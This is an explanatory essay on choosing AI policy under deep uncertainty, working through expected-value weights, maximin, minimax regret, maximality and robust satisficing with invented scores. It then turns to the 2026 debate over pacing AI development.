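Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects that cost the same. One would help workers find new roles if AGI complements human labor. The other would study how to control AI systems that might otherwise cause extinction. The projects differ in the share of the stakes that each would save.

| Project | Probability of the outcome | Stakes | Difference made | Weight |
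|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for workers | 40% | 10 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Research on control | 5% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

The research comes first, even though extinction is only an eighth as likely as complementarity. But if the foundation halves its estimate of the chance of extinction to 2.5%, the weight of the research falls to 0.025 and the help for workers comes first.

Complementarity ranks above extinction in both cases, so the ranking doesn't settle the choice. The choice depends on how many times more likely complementarity is. Multiplying the stakes by the difference each project would make gives 1 for the research and 0.1 for helping workers, so the foundation should help workers only if complementarity is more than ten times as likely as extinction. The ranking alone would be enough if the two projects had the same stakes and made the same difference.

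The foundation can sometimes choose without a precise forecast. If the evidence supports any probability of extinction from 0.01% to 12%, the weight of the research could range from 0.0001 to 0.12, and the forecast matters. But if the research would save only 0.01% of the stakes, its weight would be at most 0.012, and helping workers would be better at every probability in the range, as long as complementarity stays near 40%.

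These weights apply to the next grant, not the whole budget. If the first research grant hires the best people and a second would achieve half as much, the second has a weight of only 0.025, so the money should go to workers instead. A foundation that follows the formula can therefore end up funding work on several outcomes.

The probability in the formula must also exclude the project's own effect. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses an asteroid to explain why. If people were certain to divert it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to divert it. The reader doubts that anyone can define a similar baseline for AI, because companies already make their systems controllable to sell them. But the foundation only has to estimate what would happen without its own grant, not without any safety work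 at all.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

### Four rules for one table

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines how people should choose when they can't assign such probabilities. It quotes a definition of "deep uncertainty" that includes cases where people can list plausible alternatives but can't rank them by likelihood. Many people are in that position with the possible outcomes of AGI.

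Suppose a government has to choose between three policies. "Restrict" bans the training of anything more powerful than the first AGI systems. "Prepare" pays for safety tests, pathogen monitoring and retraining. "Accelerate" cuts taxes and rules so that companies adopt AI faster. Each column below represents the outcome the world is heading towards unless the policy changes it. The scores are invented and range from 0, which means everyone is sure to die, to 100.

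| Policy | Inertia | Complementarity | Controlling utopia | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare | 55 | 75 | 55 | 30 |
| Accelerate | 65 | 85 | 60 | 5 |

Maximin ranks policies only by their worst scores, which are 40 for Restrict, 30 for Prepare and 5 for Accelerate. A government using it would choose Restrict.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one in the same column. Under complementarity, a government that chose Restrict gets 45 when it could have had 85, so its regret is 40, the largest for that policy. The largest regret for Prepare is 20 and for Accelerate 45, both under extinction. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is Prepare.

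Maximality requires a set of admissible probability assignments, as in an imprecise credence. Under this rule, a government drops a policy only if some other policy has a higher expected score on every assignment in the set. The next table uses the four assignments from the earlier discussion of partial rankings. It leaves out the catch-all, assuming that all three policies would do equally well there.

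| Assignment | Chance of extinction | Restrict | Prepare | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33.5 | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 5% | 38.8 | 54.5 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 25% | 40.0 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 30% | 38.4 | 41.7 | 39.3 |

Prepare beats Restrict in every row, so the government drops Restrict. Accelerate is best in two rows and Prepare in the other two, so the government may choose either.

The fourth rule is robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as first asking what result would be good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If 60 is good enough, Accelerate reaches it in three columns of the first table, Prepare in one and Restrict in none, so the government should choose Accelerate.

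The rules therefore select different policies. Maximin selects Restrict, which maximality excludes. Minimax regret selects Prepare, and robust satisficing selects Accelerate. The robust satisficing result also depends on the threshold. If 40 is good enough, the rule selects Restrict, which passes in all four columns while the other two policies pass in only three.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who developed a version of this method at the research organisation RAND, call a strategy robust if it has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. If regrets of up to 20 count as small, only Prepare has small regret in every column. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining "good enough" by regret. Awkwardly, a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Adding a fourth policy that scored 90 under extinction would raise Prepare's regret there from 20 to 60, although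 Prepare would be just as good as before.

In practice, RAND researchers use far more than four futures. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if either the technologies became much better value as production grew or people learned about them by using them. They mapped the conditions that favour each policy, and a politician can use that map without having to settle on one forecast.

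### What is wrong with each rule

Maximin ignores likelihood, so the government would have to choose Restrict even if it put the probability of extinction at one in a million, and would give up 40 points under complementarity to guard against it. A milder rule finds each policy's lowest *expected* score across the admissible assignments and chooses the policy for which this is highest. In the second table these scores are 33.5, 41.7 and 39.3, which favours Prepare. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule still gives too much influence to the most pessimistic assignment. It would rank two policies equally if they did equally badly under that assignment, even if one did much better under every moderate one.

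Maximality can permit almost every option. Suppose the government admits a fifth assignment, with extinction at 60% and the other three outcomes and the catch-all at 10% each. Restrict then beats both rivals in that row (43.5 against 36.5 and 24), so it is permissible again, and the rule no longer excludes anything. Soares would consider even 60% too low. One reply is that a rule should exclude little when evidence is poor, and that the government can decide on other grounds, such as which policy is easiest to reverse. That is reasonable, but the choice then depends entirely on those other grounds.

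Robust satisficing may implicitly rely on probabilities. Counting the columns in which a policy passes gives every column the same weight, much as if all four outcomes were equally likely. The result also depends on how the list divides the possibilities. If a score of 50 is good enough, Prepare and Accelerate each pass in three columns and Restrict passes in two. But if extinction is split into rogue AI, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war, each with the same scores as before, Restrict passes in four of the six columns and comes first.

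Mogensen and Thorstad suggest counting probability assignments instead of futures. If 40 counts as good enough in the second table, Prepare passes in all four rows, Accelerate in three and Restrict in one. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the share of assignments on which a policy passes needn't be a probability, because no single assignment has to be the correct one. This argument is much weaker for counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

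They also explain why it may be better to count the assignments on which a policy is good enough, rather than those on which it is best. Suppose 60% of voters want a climate policy that mixes taxes and subsidies, and 40% want only a tax. If two versions of the mixed policy are on the ballot and split its supporters evenly, the tax wins with 40% against 30% each. If voters can approve of as many options as they like, most supporters of one mixed policy will also approve of the other, and the tax loses.

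A policy can be shown to be robust only against the futures that someone thought to include. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for testing policies and says that none is business as usual. In its "Plateau" scenario, change is gradual because AI never achieves general intelligence. A policy could do well in that scenario and still do badly under inertia, in which AGI does exist.

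Analysts can reduce the problem by revisiting their list. In an example from *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, planners test flood wall designs against many futures. They then use the results to propose new designs and revise the set of futures before testing again.

Nobody can yet check which rule gives the best results over the long run. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, people with good evidence about what works over such periods would not be so deeply uncertain.

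### Tiny chances of enormous losses

One problem with expected value is that large enough stakes can outweigh almost any improbability. Suppose the foundation counts everyone who might ever be born and raises the stakes of extinction from 1,000 to 10 trillion. The research would then come before help for workers as long as extinction had a probability above four in a trillion, and hardly any evidence about AI could change that order.

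Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational even if there is only a tiny chance he exists, because an unbeliever risks eternity in hell. They think the same idea convinces many people in AI safety that extinction risk must always take priority.

But many people worry about extinction without relying on tiny probabilities, whereas Pascal's argument is supposed to work however small the chance is. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a probability would have drastic implications, but they think nobody has justified it.

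A series of small risks can add up to a large one, which is a problem for people who would ignore every probability below a cutoff, such as one in 100,000. Suppose a laboratory has a one in a million chance each day of releasing a deadly pathogen. Each day's risk is below the cutoff, but over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the chance of a release is roughly 1%.

Another option is to cap the stakes, so that no outcome can count for more than, say, 1,000. This protects the foundation from Pascal's argument, but someone has to defend the cap. Anyone who thinks losing humanity's whole future is far worse than losing everyone alive today will consider the cap too low.

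A third reply is that remote possibilities exist on both sides. Pascal's critics imagine a god who punishes believers, and safety research might likewise help someone build a dangerous system sooner. People could ignore the remote chances of benefit and harm if the two cancelled exactly, but we have no particular reason to think they do.

### When an action could help or harm

Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless form from a serious one. An example of the harmless form is helping a stranger across the road, which delays a few drivers and could change who is born and so alter the world centuries later. Not helping could do as much good or harm, and nobody has a reason to expect either choice to turn out better. The serious form arises when people have good reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other,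 as in DiGiovanni's example of a pause, which could give safety researchers time or hand the lead to careless developers.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) combines the serious form of cluelessness with maximality. Even a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria has unknown effects on population, politics and technology. If those effects are bad enough under some admissible probability assignments, a person concerned with the whole future may not be required to prefer this charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.

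For AGI, this is a reason to doubt confident claims about what a policy will do over centuries. It doesn't support doing nothing, because inaction also has unknown long-run effects. The argument is less troubling over shorter periods, when some effects can be observed. For example, an engineer can find out next month whether a safety test catches a dangerous model.

### Policies for many estimates of the risk

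Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Monitoring sewage for unfamiliar pathogens is a good example, since it would help against an ordinary flu as well as an engineered virus.

A reader of their essay asks whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Without that condition, a government might fund many useful measures that are too weak to prevent a disaster. Prepare, for example, does reasonably well in three columns but scores 20 points lower than Restrict under extinction. Testing policies against only one scenario favours cheap measures if that scenario is negligible risk and drastic ones if it is extinction.

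Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that drastic measures against superintelligence could do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It instead proposes resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A summary of the essay lists four kinds of resilience policy: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills needed for technical and political defences, taking measures that help whatever path AI takes, and taking measures that assume people stay in control. The last kind doesn't meet the standard of suiting many estimates, because it depends on one side of the dispute being right.

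By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wanted a broad portfolio centered on resilience, with alignment as only one part. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the present for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach some of the same conclusions from a very different forecast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say they think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. But they reject the view that everything depends on alignment, and want people to prepare for new weapons, for small groups using AI to seize power and for questions about the rights of digital beings. Kapoor and colleagues could join them in supporting better defences against bioweapons, even if the two groups disagree about which outcome is most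 likely.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. In the opening example, suppose the foundation's 5% for extinction is an average of two equally likely cases, 2.5% and 7.5%. Choosing research now has an expected weight of 0.05. If the foundation could find out which case is true, it would help workers in the first case (0.04) and fund research in the second (0.075), for an average of 0.0575. That is 15% more than choosing research now, and the whole gain comes from the first case, where the foundation switches from research to helping workers. The real gain would probably be smaller, because forecasters would learn only a little about extinction from even the best questions researchers have found.

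Time to learn is worth more when a mistake is hard to undo. A government can lift a restriction, but it can't recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

One way to keep options open is to build tools for slowing AI development before deciding whether to use them. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could support this as insurance. But one signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse, and a government with the power to stop AI development might use it for the wrong reasons.

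### The argument over pacing AI

Amodei went further on 30 November 2026 and outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments by the companies
- mandatory outside testing
- independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- slowing the most advanced development when safety has not kept up

The speed limit would make a company wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The government could also block releases or training that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

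*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on superintelligence, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep people in control.

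Some critics object to the plan's costs and to who would bear them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller companies can't. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models carry risks too, especially if people can download and modify them. Sacks's objection would matter even if extinction were quite likely, since a badly designed law could waste money without making anyone safer. In September he had made a different objection, which does depend on the probability of harm, when he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic".

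Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In his November plan, Amodei partly answers this by asking for binding law. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

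Other critics think the plan would make too little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, testing and evaluators. But his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues.

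Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, but say even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

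Amodei and Lifland could agree that extinction is less likely than continuity and still disagree about the pause, because they differ on how much a given delay would improve safety. As a rough calculation, suppose the waiting period delays the most useful AI by four months, and that such AI would save three million lives a year. The delay would then lead to a million deaths that the AI could have prevented. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000.

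If the chance of extinction is 5%, the delay has to remove only one four-hundredth of the risk to save as many lives as it loses. At 0.1%, it has to remove an eighth, which is a lot to expect from four months. At 0.01%, even removing the whole risk would save only 800,000 lives on average, fewer than would be lost to the delay. The calculation leaves out smaller disasters that a delay might prevent and the danger that a less careful country uses those months to catch up.
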